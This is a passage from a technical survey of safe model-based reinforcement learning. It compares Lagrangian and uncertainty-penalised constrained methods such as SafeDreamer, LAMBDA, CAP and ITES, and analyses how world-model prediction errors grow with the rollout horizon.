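As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, introduced an agent called LAMBDA that uses the *augmented Lagrangian*. This method adds a term that keeps each new multiplier near the previous one. With $\Delta = \hat J_C(\pi) - b$ for the excess cost and $\lambda_k$ for the current multiplier, the inner problem becomes

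$$\min_{\lambda_p \ge 0}\left[-\lambda_p \Delta + \frac{1}{2\mu}(\lambda_p - \lambda_k)^2\right]$$

The number $\mu$ sets how far the multiplier may move. (The paper prints $1/\mu$ in place of $1/(2\mu)$, but its update rule requires the factor of 2.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\; \lambda_k + \mu\Delta)$$

Substituting this back gives the amount to subtract from the predicted reward:

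$$\Psi = \begin{cases}\lambda_k\Delta + \dfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \lambda_k + \mu\Delta \ge 0\\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the first case, the gradient of $\Psi$ is $(\lambda_k + \mu\Delta)\nabla_\theta \hat J_C$, so the policy already responds to the new multiplier, and a large violation affects it immediately.

Suppose the limit is 2, $\mu$ is 0.1 and the multiplier starts at 0.3. The model first predicts a cost of 5. After some training, the predicted cost falls to 1.

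| Update | Predicted cost | Excess $\Delta$ | Old multiplier | $\Psi$ | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, above the limit | 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.35 | 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Second, below the limit | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.05 × 1 = −0.55 | 0.6 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 |

After the second update, the policy meets the limit but cost still has a weight of 0.5. If the predicted cost stays at 1, the multiplier takes five more updates to reach zero. The agent then pursues reward alone until its cost exceeds the limit again.

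The rule is also slow to respond when the excess shrinks. If the excess falls from 3 to 2 to 1, the multiplier still rises at every step and can end up too high. A variant called the PID Lagrangian also accounts for the current excess and how fast the cost is rising. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes it as a remedy for oscillation near the limit. One of SafeDreamer's two planning variants uses it, while the trained actor uses the augmented Lagrangian.

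### How SafeDreamer trains a safe actor

SafeDreamer adds a cost predictor and a cost critic to DreamerV3. Huang and colleagues published it in 2023 and revised it in 2024. In the variant that trains a safe actor, each round of learning goes as follows:

1. The program draws stored sequences and updates the world model.
2. From the states in these sequences, the actor runs 15-step rollouts in the model, which predicts a reward and a cost at each step.
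3. The program computes two λ-returns for each state, $R^\lambda$ from rewards and $C^\lambda$ from costs, both with $\lambda = 0.95$. The reward critic and the cost critic each learn to predict their own return.
4. The actor and the multiplier are updated from these returns, and the actor then collects more experience.

The cost critic matters because a danger may lie beyond the 15 steps. Most states have a cost return of zero and a few have a large one, which makes ordinary regression difficult. Each critic therefore predicts probabilities for a set of values on a logarithmic scale, and the program calculates the critic's estimate from those probabilities.

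With brackets added to make the signs clear, the paper gives the actor's loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{15}\Big[\operatorname{sg}\big(R^\lambda_t\big) + \eta\,\mathrm{H}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)] - \Psi\big(\operatorname{sg}(C^\lambda_t),\lambda_p,\mu\big)\Big]$$

Taken literally, this loss gives the actor no gradient from reward or cost, because $\operatorname{sg}$ stops the gradients of both returns and the formula has no $\log\pi_\theta$ term like the one in Reinforce. Only the entropy bonus would affect the actor, making it more random. The main text and the appendix both describe the estimator as stochastic backpropagation, which differentiates through the rollout. The first Dreamer and LAMBDA, the source of the penalty term, also do this. The stop-gradient signs are therefore most likely a mistake in the formula. If so, the actor learns from the slope of the predicted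 cost, and its learning depends on the outputs of the cost predictor and critic changing smoothly near a hazard.

The limit is also stricter than it looks. Huang and colleagues set it to 2 instead of 0 for tasks with camera images, because a slightly inaccurate model predicts a small cost even in a completely safe state. But when they update the actor and the multiplier, they compare the limit with the sum of the cost returns over the rollout instead of their average, and a sum of 2 over 15 steps is an average of only 0.13.

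Both the actor and the multiplier learn from predicted cost. If the model fails to predict a hazard, the multiplier falls even while the real robot keeps hitting the hazard. Only better predictions, learned from the recorded collisions, can correct this.

### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using 64-by-64-pixel images from front and rear cameras. In four tasks, a simple "point" robot had to reach goals among hazards (at two levels of difficulty), push a box to a target, or press buttons while avoiding moving objects. In the fifth, a two-wheeled car had to reach goals. The researchers ran each experiment five times for 2 million steps and measured reward and cost over 10 test episodes of 1,000 steps. A robot can keep cost low in these tasks by standing still, because it starts in a safe place.

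The safe actor earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3% lower cost. In the easier goal task and the pushing task, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost. In a racing game where skidding incurs a cost, the safe actor earned 763 points with an average cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3 earned 775 with a cost of 580.

For the comparison with LAMBDA, Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's cost limit from 25 to 2 to match SafeDreamer's, but the papers define predicted cost differently. LAMBDA averages it over the states of a rollout, whereas SafeDreamer sums it. Under these definitions, the same limit is about 15 times as strict for SafeDreamer. Keeping the reward at such a low cost is still an improvement, but some of the 94.3% may come from the tighter limit rather than the better world model.

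Latyshev and colleagues compared their system, SPOWL, with SafeDreamer on the same five tasks, using sensor readings instead of images. SPOWL trains a policy with the augmented Lagrangian and switches between that policy and a short-range planner. Its world model does not reconstruct observations. The table gives reward and cost per episode after 5 million steps, and includes TD-MPC2, the unconstrained planner SPOWL builds on.

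| Task | SafeDreamer: reward / cost | SPOWL: reward / cost | TD-MPC2, no safety: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals, easier | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Point robot, goals, harder | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| Point robot, pushing | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| Point robot, buttons | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| Car, goals | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |

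In three of the tasks, SPOWL kept about 90% or more of the unconstrained reward with a cost of less than 2. In the harder goal task and the button task, staying safe still reduced the reward by at least half. SafeDreamer did much worse here than its results with images suggest. When Huang and colleagues tested it on sensor readings, they reformatted the readings to make them easier to model, which may explain part of the gap. SPOWL does not handle images.

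SPOWL's final costs were low, but it violated safety constraints early in training. In the easier goal task, its cost during training averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 13 per 1,000 steps. Latyshev and colleagues call these early violations the system's most notable limitation.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same Lagrangian idea to robot policies that follow language instructions. It uses rollouts in a video model and again keeps cost separate from reward.

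### When the model is unsure about the cost

A predicted cost below the limit means little if the model has hardly seen the situation. LAMBDA handles this with a Bayesian world model, which represents many plausible sets of network weights instead of one. Training a separate ensemble of such large models would be expensive. As and colleagues instead record how the weights vary during training, fit a Gaussian distribution to them and draw five sets. The agent then solves

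$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\; J_R(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P}\; J_C(\pi,p)\le b$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of plausible models. Suppose the five models predict rewards of 8, 9, 9, 10 and 12 for a policy, and costs of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 6. LAMBDA uses a reward of 12 and a cost of 6. With a limit of 2, it rejects the policy, although four of the five models consider it acceptable. The high reward estimate encourages the agent to explore, which pure pessimism would discourage. The two maxima may come from different models, so the agent may be planning for a combination that none of them predicts.

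Five samples offer limited protection. If 10% of the plausible models predict a particular danger, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that none of the five does. The program draws new samples for every update, so the warning appears in only some updates.

In tests by As and colleagues on six tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, LAMBDA was the only agent to meet the limit of 25 on every task. It trained for 1 or 2 million steps, while the model-free agents had 10 million, or 100 million for a four-legged robot. Replacing the two maxima with averages led to less safe policies with lower rewards. LAMBDA failed to learn the box-pushing task, which the researchers attribute to the robot's limited view of the scene.

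Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the uncertainty to the cost itself. Their method, CAP, requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]\le b$$

where the expectation is over predicted trajectories, $u$ measures uncertainty about the next state and $\kappa$ sets its weight. The justification is a bound on how much the true cost can exceed the predicted cost. The gap is at most the model's error at each step, added up along the predicted path and multiplied by a number that reflects how much future cost can vary. If $\kappa u$ is at least as large as this error term everywhere, any policy that meets the limit in the model also meets it in reality.

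For tasks with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the following choice of $u$, suitably scaled, gives this guarantee with probability $1-\delta$:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried the action in that state. A slightly larger value covers every policy used during training. But the guarantee requires many visits. With 64 states, 4 actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 visits to each combination of state and action, $u$ is 0.89. On the scale used in the proof, an error of 1 means that the predicted and true outcomes don't overlap at all. Reducing $u$ to 0.09 would take 10,000 visits to each combination.

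In practice, CAP therefore uses a rougher measure of uncertainty and adjusts $\kappa$ after every real episode:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\kappa + \alpha(J_C^{\text{real}} - b)\big)$$

This update resembles the multiplier's, but $\kappa$ sets how much the agent distrusts its model, while the multiplier sets the weight of cost against reward. $\kappa$ also responds to real cost instead of predicted cost. Suppose the limit is 2, and a plan has a predicted cost of 1.5 and a total uncertainty of 4. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the adjusted cost is 1.9 and the plan passes. If the real cost is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, $\kappa$ rises to 0.25. The same plan then has an adjusted cost of 2.5, and the agent rejects it.

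In a simulated running task with a speed limit, CAP broke the limit in an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method, reached a similar return after ten times as many steps, with 108 violations. In the racing game, where any skid counted as a violation, CAP had about 93 unsafe episodes out of 200. CAP selects actions by planning, so these results don't show how well its cost estimate would work for training an actor.

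For tasks without images, CAP uses a rougher measure of uncertainty, the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. Chua and colleagues warned that such a spread can take arbitrary values far from the training data, where the measure matters most. For tasks with images, CAP uses the disagreement between the networks, which is a better signal far from the training data.

SPOWL averages the estimates of its five cost critics to form a training target. Latyshev and colleagues chose the average after comparing several ways of combining the estimates. Taking the highest, the most pessimistic option, exaggerated the cost and led to worse policies, while taking the lowest led to dangerous violations.

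### What does a limit on average cost permit?

A limit on expected cost treats many small harms and one large harm as equal if their averages match. The table compares three invented policies by their average cost and by their average cost over the worst 5% of episodes, a tail-risk measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

| Policy | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
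| Two light bumps (cost 1 each) in every episode | 2 | 2 |
| A crash (cost 100) in 2% of episodes | 2 | 40 |
| A crash (cost 100) in 0.01% of episodes | 0.01 | 0.2 |

A limit of 2 on the average permits all three. A limit of 10 on the CVaR rules out the second but still permits the third, whose crashes are too rare to push even the average of the worst 5% above the limit. The designer would have to use a much smaller tail to detect these crashes, and the agent would need tens of thousands of rollouts to estimate it. Rollouts take little compute, but they include the crash only if the world model has learned that it can happen.

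Short rollouts also create a problem for tail-risk objectives. If a 15-step rollout ends with an ordinary cost critic's estimate of average future cost, that average hides any rare catastrophe after the last step. A tail-risk objective therefore needs a critic that also predicts the spread of future cost. Yang, Simão and colleagues built one in 2021 for Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, a model-free method that limits the CVaR.

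One defence of average limits is that they can be strict if the designer chooses the cost well. As and colleagues point out that when the cost is 1 in a harmful state and 0 elsewhere, the limit bounds the probability of harm. A limit of 0.001 allows harm in at most one episode in a thousand. The designer can also make a limit stricter by raising the cost of a crash from 100 to 10,000. But strict limits require the model to predict very small probabilities accurately, and Huang and colleagues could not rely on their cost model to distinguish zero from a small positive number.

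Another approach is to apply the safety limit to each episode instead of to the average across episodes. Sauté RL, a 2022 method that Huang and colleagues describe, adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state and changes the reward so that the agent learns not to exceed the budget. In theory, this can meet the limit with probability 1, but Huang and colleagues report that this and other model-free methods still had violations in random environments, even with a limit of zero. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that two standard methods for constrained learning, PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization, also do not guarantee that any particular trajectory is safe.

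Ma and colleagues ran CAP and several versions with a fixed $\kappa$ in 100 random grid worlds. From the second episode on, the fixed versions' average cost was below the limit, but the number of policies that broke the limit kept rising because a weight that suited one world was too low for another. With an adaptive $\kappa$, no policy broke the limit in any world.

Test results can also miss rare accidents. The SafeDreamer experiments used five runs with 10 test episodes each, or 50 episodes per task. Even if none of those episodes contained an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence.

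### Choosing safe subgoals

A limit can also lead an agent to do nothing. In a maze where the direct route to the goal leads into a wall, the agent must first move away from the goal, which lowers its reward. If walls also carry a cost, standing still may look best. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) divides the problem between two policies. A high-level policy picks a nearby subgoal every $k$ steps, and a low-level policy controls the robot's joints to reach it.

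Their system, ITES, checks safety at both levels. The high-level policy minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{high}} = -Q(s,g) + \beta_{\text{adj}}L_{\text{adj}}(s,g) - \beta_{\text{safe}}\,p_{\text{safe}}(g\mid s) + \lambda_p\,Q_c(s,g)$$

where $g$ is the subgoal and $Q$ estimates the later reward. The second term keeps the subgoal within about $k$ steps' reach. The third rewards subgoals that a learned cost model considers safe, with a fixed weight. That was not enough on its own, because the policy sometimes chose a safe spot behind an obstacle. The last term therefore adds a cost critic $Q_c$, which estimates the cost for the rest of the episode, with a Lagrange multiplier as its weight.

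The world model is used to train the low-level policy, which could hit something even on the way to a safe subgoal. Training rolls this policy forward for a random number of steps, fewer than $k$, and checks whether the last state is safe. Checking one random step estimates the average safety of the whole rollout. Adding up the cost of every step worked worse, which Gorbov and colleagues attribute to exploding gradients and accumulating prediction errors.

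The ITES experiments used two mazes with a four-legged "ant" robot and a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success / cost | SafeDreamer: success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% / 15.2 | 0% / 13.0 |
| Ant, W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% / 183.0 | 0% / 216.3 |
| Arm pushing an object | 25 | 42% / 12.8 | 0% / 6.7 |

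SafeDreamer's low costs in the first and third tasks are of little value because it never completed either task. The subgoals clearly helped, but they required prior knowledge. For each task, an engineer must specify how a state translates into a possible subgoal, which would be difficult with camera images.

The paper also states that ITES met the cost limit of 25 consistently across runs, but it appears not to have done so in the C-shaped maze, where the average cost was 15.2 with a spread of 17.3. If that spread is the standard deviation between the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 13.7.

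On the easier goal task from Safety Gym, Gorbov and colleagues also trained a version without the high-level policy. It used the same kind of imagined safety check over 10 steps, but its safety cost was much higher than the full system's. They could not extend the check because the world model's predictions diverged beyond 10 steps.

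## Why do prediction errors grow with the horizon, and how fast?

Gorbov and colleagues' model could manage 10 steps. That would be too few for the braking car, which needed 25, or the crossroads task, which needed more than 75. How far ahead a model can usefully predict depends on the size of its one-step error and on how later steps change that error.

### A wrong model with a wrong input

A one-step model predicts the next state and then uses that prediction as its next input. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, distinguish two sources of error. The model is imperfect, so it would be slightly wrong even with a correct input, and after the first step its input is wrong as well. Suppose the delivery robot's model places it 1 centimetre too far from the stairs after one step. That error would affect later predictions even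 if the model were perfect from then on, and an imperfect model adds new errors to it.

The wrong input may also be "fake", meaning that it could never occur. After several steps, a predicted camera image might show a door frame running through the robot's arm. The model was trained only on real scenes, so it never learned what should follow this one. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes the same mismatch in video models, which train on recorded frames but later run on frames they have generated. A model's error on recorded data is therefore a poor guide to its error when it runs on its own outputs.

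### A limit on the error after H steps

Let $s_h$ be the true state after $h$ steps and $\hat s_h$ the predicted one, with the same actions in both. The environment moves by the function $f$ and the model by $\hat f$. Suppose the model's one-step error is never more than $\varepsilon$, and one step of the model never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor $L$, called its *Lipschitz constant*. The distance between prediction and truth, $e_h = \lVert \hat s_h - s_h\rVert$, then satisfies

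$$e_{h+1} \le \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(\hat s_h,a_h) - \hat f(s_h,a_h)\rVert}_{\text{wrong input}} + \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(s_h,a_h) - f(s_h,a_h)\rVert}_{\text{wrong model}} \le L\,e_h + \varepsilon$$

If the first state is correct, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon$ after two and $\varepsilon + L\varepsilon + L^2\varepsilon$ after three. After $H$ steps, the sum is

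$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

or $H\varepsilon$ if $L$ is exactly 1. *SJEPA* (2026) gives this formula for latent models, with an extra term $L^H e_0$ for an error $e_0$ in the starting state. The table shows the limit for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, or 1 centimetre if the state is a position in metres.

| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.093 | 0.099 |
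| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 505 | 12.8 million |

When $L$ is below 1, the limit never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, which is 0.1 in the first row. When $L$ is above 1, the limit grows exponentially with the horizon, so a more accurate model helps little. Cutting the one-step error to a tenth makes the usable horizon ten times as long when $L$ is 1, but adds at most 24 steps when $L$ is 1.1 and fewer than 6 when it is 1.5. For a class of chaotic systems, *Certified World Models* (2026) likewise finds that the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the model's accuracy.

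$L$ describes whether small differences shrink, stay the same or grow. Two marbles rolling in a bowl with friction end up close together wherever they started, so $L$ is below 1. Two carts rolling at the same speed stay the same distance apart, so $L$ is 1. Two pencils balanced on their tips at slightly different angles move apart faster and faster, so $L$ is above 1. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), values above 1 are normal in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot makes a lot of contact with objects.

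Because $L$ is the largest factor anywhere, one location can determine it. If two robots stand 1 centimetre apart at the top of the stairs, one may stay there while the other falls. That spot makes $L$ so large that the limit is useless for the whole corridor, even though small differences hardly grow elsewhere.

The error can also be split into two terms using the environment's $L$ and the model's one-step error at the predicted states. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use both splits to prove that the error bound holds with the smaller of the two constants, if $\varepsilon$ bounds the one-step error at every state. They prove this for random dynamics too, and show that no smaller bound is possible for linear deterministic models. Both splits need an assumption about states outside the recorded data. *Beyond a single latent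 space* (2026) states this explicitly for latent models, where the condition on $L$ must cover the predicted states as well as the recorded ones.

Making the model smoother lowers its $L$, but Timor and colleagues warn that it may also increase the one-step error. Suppose two real states 10 centimetres apart move to 20 centimetres apart. A model with an $L$ of 1 can predict next states at most 10 centimetres apart, so at least one of its two predictions is off by 5 centimetres or more.

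### A wall inside the error band

Suppose a rollout with $L = 1.1$ and a one-step error of 1 centimetre predicts that the delivery robot will pass 30 centimetres from a wall. If the prediction is for step 14, the true position is within 28 centimetres of the predicted one, so the robot will not hit the wall. At step 15, the error can reach 32 centimetres, so the robot could hit the wall. At step 25, the error can reach 98 centimetres. The predicted cost is zero in all three cases, because the cost predictor uses only the predicted position.

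The same error changes the predicted reward much less. If the reward is the distance covered in metres, a position error of 50 centimetres changes it by at most 0.5. But the cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot hits the wall, so the predicted cost is off by 1 if the error makes the model miss the collision. The error can also make the model predict collisions on routes that are clear. A model can therefore be accurate enough to teach a robot to move quickly but too inaccurate to teach it which fast routes are safe.

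An agent could require a margin as wide as the band, but at 25 steps it would have to stay about 1 metre from every wall, which rules out every path through a corridor 1.5 metres wide. A 30-centimetre margin would be enough at that horizon only if the model's one-step error were no more than about 3 millimetres.

### From wrong transitions to wrong values

Policy learning uses predicted returns, so errors in predicted states matter through their effect on value. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits this effect. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

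$$\big|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\big| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the true expected return of a policy, $\hat V^\pi$ is its expected return in the model, and $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in predicted reward. The transition error $\varepsilon_T$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 2, when they don't overlap, so half of it is the share of probability that the model misplaces.

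Without discounting, over $H$ steps, the limit becomes

$$\varepsilon_R H + \varepsilon_T\,\frac{H(H-1)}{4}$$

An error in a predicted reward changes only that reward, so $H$ of them add up to $\varepsilon_R H$. The second term grows with the square of $H$ because a wrong transition can affect every later reward. The first transition can affect $H-1$ rewards, the next $H-2$, and so on, for a total of $H(H-1)/2$. Multiplying this total by the misplaced probability $\varepsilon_T/2$ gives the second term.

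Lobel and Parr show that this count is too high for long horizons. It adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. They instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, which keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon_T/2$ of its size at each step. The table compares the results for a model that misplaces 1% of the probability per step and predicts rewards perfectly.

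| Steps | Highest possible return | Classic limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 400 | 400 | 798 | 302 |

The error therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon only while the overlap is large. After that, it grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, because the prediction has little accuracy left to lose. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows that no general limit on the error can be lower than the one it derives, by constructing an environment that reaches that limit. In this environment, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, but the model predicts a small chance of leaving it at each step. The paper concludes that improvements have to come from how designers train the model, since better analysis of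 the gap will not help.

If a harm ends the episode, it can occur only once, so the same overlap argument gives a tighter bound. The error in the harm's predicted probability is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon_T/2)^H$, which grows roughly in proportion to $H$ at first. This error can still exceed a safety limit within a few steps, because safety limits are usually small. Brorholt and colleagues, for example, allowed a risk of 5%. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the error can exceed 5% at the sixth step and reach 63% after 100 steps. This worst case occurs when every misplaced outcome is a missed or falsely predicted accident.

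The lemma's error term $\varepsilon_T$ also doesn't depend on how far the predicted state is from the true one. A deterministic model that is always 1 millimetre off has the maximum $\varepsilon_T$ of 2, the same as one that is off by a kilometre. The 2018 paper by Asadi and colleagues instead bounds value error using distances between states. However, its bound requires the reward to change gradually with distance, so it doesn't cover a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a wall. Neither result guarantees much for a slightly inaccurate deterministic model and a hazard with a sharp edge.

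### Do errors really grow without end?

These limits describe the worst case. To find out how errors behave in practice, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained one-step neural networks on systems whose stability they could set. Each system had three state variables and followed

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \omega_t$$

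where $\omega_t$ is noise of up to 0.01 in each variable. The matrix $A$ had one number $\rho$, the system's *pole*, all along its diagonal and random entries above it. If $\rho$ is below 1, a disturbance eventually dies out. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows. The researchers trained each network on 100 trajectories with random actions, tested it on 100 others, and measured the squared error at every step of the prediction.

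In stable systems, the error soon levelled off. For poles up to 0.5, the time it took to level off was proportional to the time it took for the starting state's effect to fade, which was about 7 steps at a pole of 0.1 and 22 at 0.5. Accuracy fell quickly as the pole approached 1. Above 1, the errors grew too fast for the researchers to plot.

A stable system can level off even when $L$ is above 1. Take a system with two variables and

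$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ten steps shrink any error to a fiftieth of its size or less, even though a single step can lengthen an error by a factor of 1.21. This is because the first step turns the error towards a direction in which later steps shrink it. The formula's bound is a 6.6-fold increase over 10 steps because it applies the worst-case growth factor at every step.

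An error curve can be level even when the predictions aren't useful. Each of the 100 trajectories had its own random $A$ and $B$, so the network could not predict what an action would do. When the researchers removed the effect of the actions, the error fell about a hundredfold. On the original systems, always predicting zero worked about as well as the neural network. A stable system stays near zero whatever the model predicts, which is enough to keep the error from growing. Lambert and colleagues say that in most cases the error levels off when the predictions are already useless for control.

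An error can also stop growing because the system's states stay within a limited range. In one example, the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose chaotic path circles two points and stays near them, the error grew to about the distance between the points and then oscillated. Similarly, a model of a robot in a corridor 2 metres wide cannot be wrong by more than 2 metres sideways, but once the error nears that limit, the prediction no longer shows which wall the robot is near.

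The researchers also varied other properties of the system and the model:

| What they varied | Effect on the prediction error |
|---|---|
| Noise, up to 15 times the default | Higher error, but no faster growth |
| Number of state variables, from 3 to 81 | Much larger errors if the entries of $A$ stay the same size, since $A$ then stretches errors more; no faster growth once they limit this |
| Amount of training data | Little improvement beyond 10 trajectories |
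| Network size | Little difference |
| Kind of model | Large differences on simulated robots, but the best kind changed from task to task |

The findings on data and network size come from simple linear systems, and a world model trained on camera images may need far more of both. A more general finding is that predictions were more accurate where there was more training data. On the simulated robots, one-step errors fell towards the end of each run, when the controllers had brought the robots close to their targets and the data were probably dense. A robot that rarely falls has the least data on the states just before a fall, so its model may be least accurate there.

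The simulated robots were a cart balancing a pole, an arm reaching for a point, and a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four propellers). Their error curves differed widely in size and shape. For the arm, predictions clearly improved when the network received the sine and cosine of each joint angle instead of the angle itself. An angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 when a joint completes a turn, although the joint has barely moved. The sine and cosine change smoothly, so the network does not have to learn that jump.

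Lambert and colleagues also used data from two real robots. The first was a 27-gram quadrotor, whose flights lasted 1 to 5 seconds and mostly ended in a loss of control or a collision. Predictions were more accurate with data recorded at a lower control frequency, even though the same number of steps then covered more time. With very short steps, the real change between two measurements can be smaller than the sensor noise. The second was a four-legged robot with 52 state variables and 60 action variables. Models that predicted its whole next state were less accurate than models that predicted only the change in state.

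### When the policy reacts to the error

In most of these tests, the model received the actions from the recorded run. In a rollout for policy learning, the policy chooses the actions from the predicted states, so an error in the predicted position leads to a different action and then a different next state. When Lambert and colleagues recomputed the actions in this way, the error rose about tenfold for all three simulated robots.

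In a policy rollout, $L$ therefore has to describe the policy and the dynamics together. A policy that steers back to the middle of the corridor can shrink a position error, while one that chooses which side of an obstacle to pass based on a few centimetres can turn a small error into a different route. Lambert and colleagues expected smoother controllers to help but found no clear trend. Many published error curves use recorded actions, so they may greatly understate the error in the rollouts that train a policy. The policy also changes during training, so a model that was accurate for an earlier policy may not be accurate for the current one.

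### Measurements on latent and video models

Newer models keep a memory, predict in a latent space or generate video, and their errors rarely follow the simple formula. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured how much small latent models increase the distance between two states. They ran a model for 20 steps from pairs of latent states, using the same actions for both states in a pair, then divided the final distance by the initial one. The 95th percentile of this ratio was about 2.5 for a simulated pendulum, 3 for a cart with a pole and 5 for videos of drifting handwritten digits. These ratios correspond to growth factors of 1.05 to 1.08 per step, a little below the 1.1 in the earlier table. An extra training term reduced the ratio to about 1 for the digit model, but did not bring it below 1 for either control task.

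Such measurements on rollouts are more informative than a factor computed from the model's weights. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied models that predict changes in a network of connected items, such as software tools that call one another. They derived the same kind of limit, with a factor that depends on the connections and the weights. For a fully connected network, the factor was about 225, yet none of three runs diverged and the error stayed nearly flat up to 32 steps. For a network with a few heavily connected hubs, the factor was 24, but all three runs diverged.

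The growth rate alone is also a poor way to choose a model. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of model 10 real steps and had them predict the next 90 without further observations. The error of MoSim, which learns equations of motion and uses only the preceding state, grew exponentially, while the errors of a transformer, a diffusion model and the recurrent model from DreamerV3 grew much less. Yet in a task with a spinning object, MoSim had the lowest mean squared error over the 90 steps, at 0.63, compared with 2.3 for the diffusion model, 64 for the transformer and 342 for the recurrent model. On the game Pong, MoSim was the worst of the four. Li and colleagues suggest that the other models gradually lose information about the starting state and rely instead on general knowledge of the dynamics. In safety applications, the lost information could include where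 a particular person is standing.

*Tape* (2026) tests how agents cope with changed rules. In its experiments, the prediction error of a model similar to DreamerV3 grew about fourfold by step 16. If each step had added the same error, it would have grown sixteenfold. Even so, the agent gained little from planning more than 10 steps ahead when the rules changed.

Video models can now run for much longer. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) compared twelve ways of compressing images on predicted videos of robot manipulation that ran for 64 seconds (1,280 frames), and none of the predictions collapsed. The Fréchet video distance measures the gap between the statistics of predicted and real videos. It grew by 0.8 to 2.7 per second for eleven of the methods and by 14.5 per second for the twelfth, Wan 2.2. Wan 2.2 had the best image quality at the start, but by about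 9 seconds it had fallen behind every version of the paper's own method on a standard measure of pixel accuracy.

Testing only a few frames would therefore have led to choosing the wrong model. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing two ways of using past frames, which differed little over short horizons but clearly by 64 frames. Neither study measured whether the model predicted collisions correctly, and an image can look right overall while showing the gripper on the wrong side of a glass.

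Longer rollouts can work better than short ones even though prediction errors grow. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on recorded data with rollouts that often ran for 64 to 512 steps and stopped when an ensemble's uncertainty became too high. Shorter rollouts did worse because they relied more on the critic, which greatly overestimated later rewards. The benchmarks measured reward, so the result does not show that such long rollouts also predict rare accidents.

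## Can a model be trained to stay accurate over more steps?

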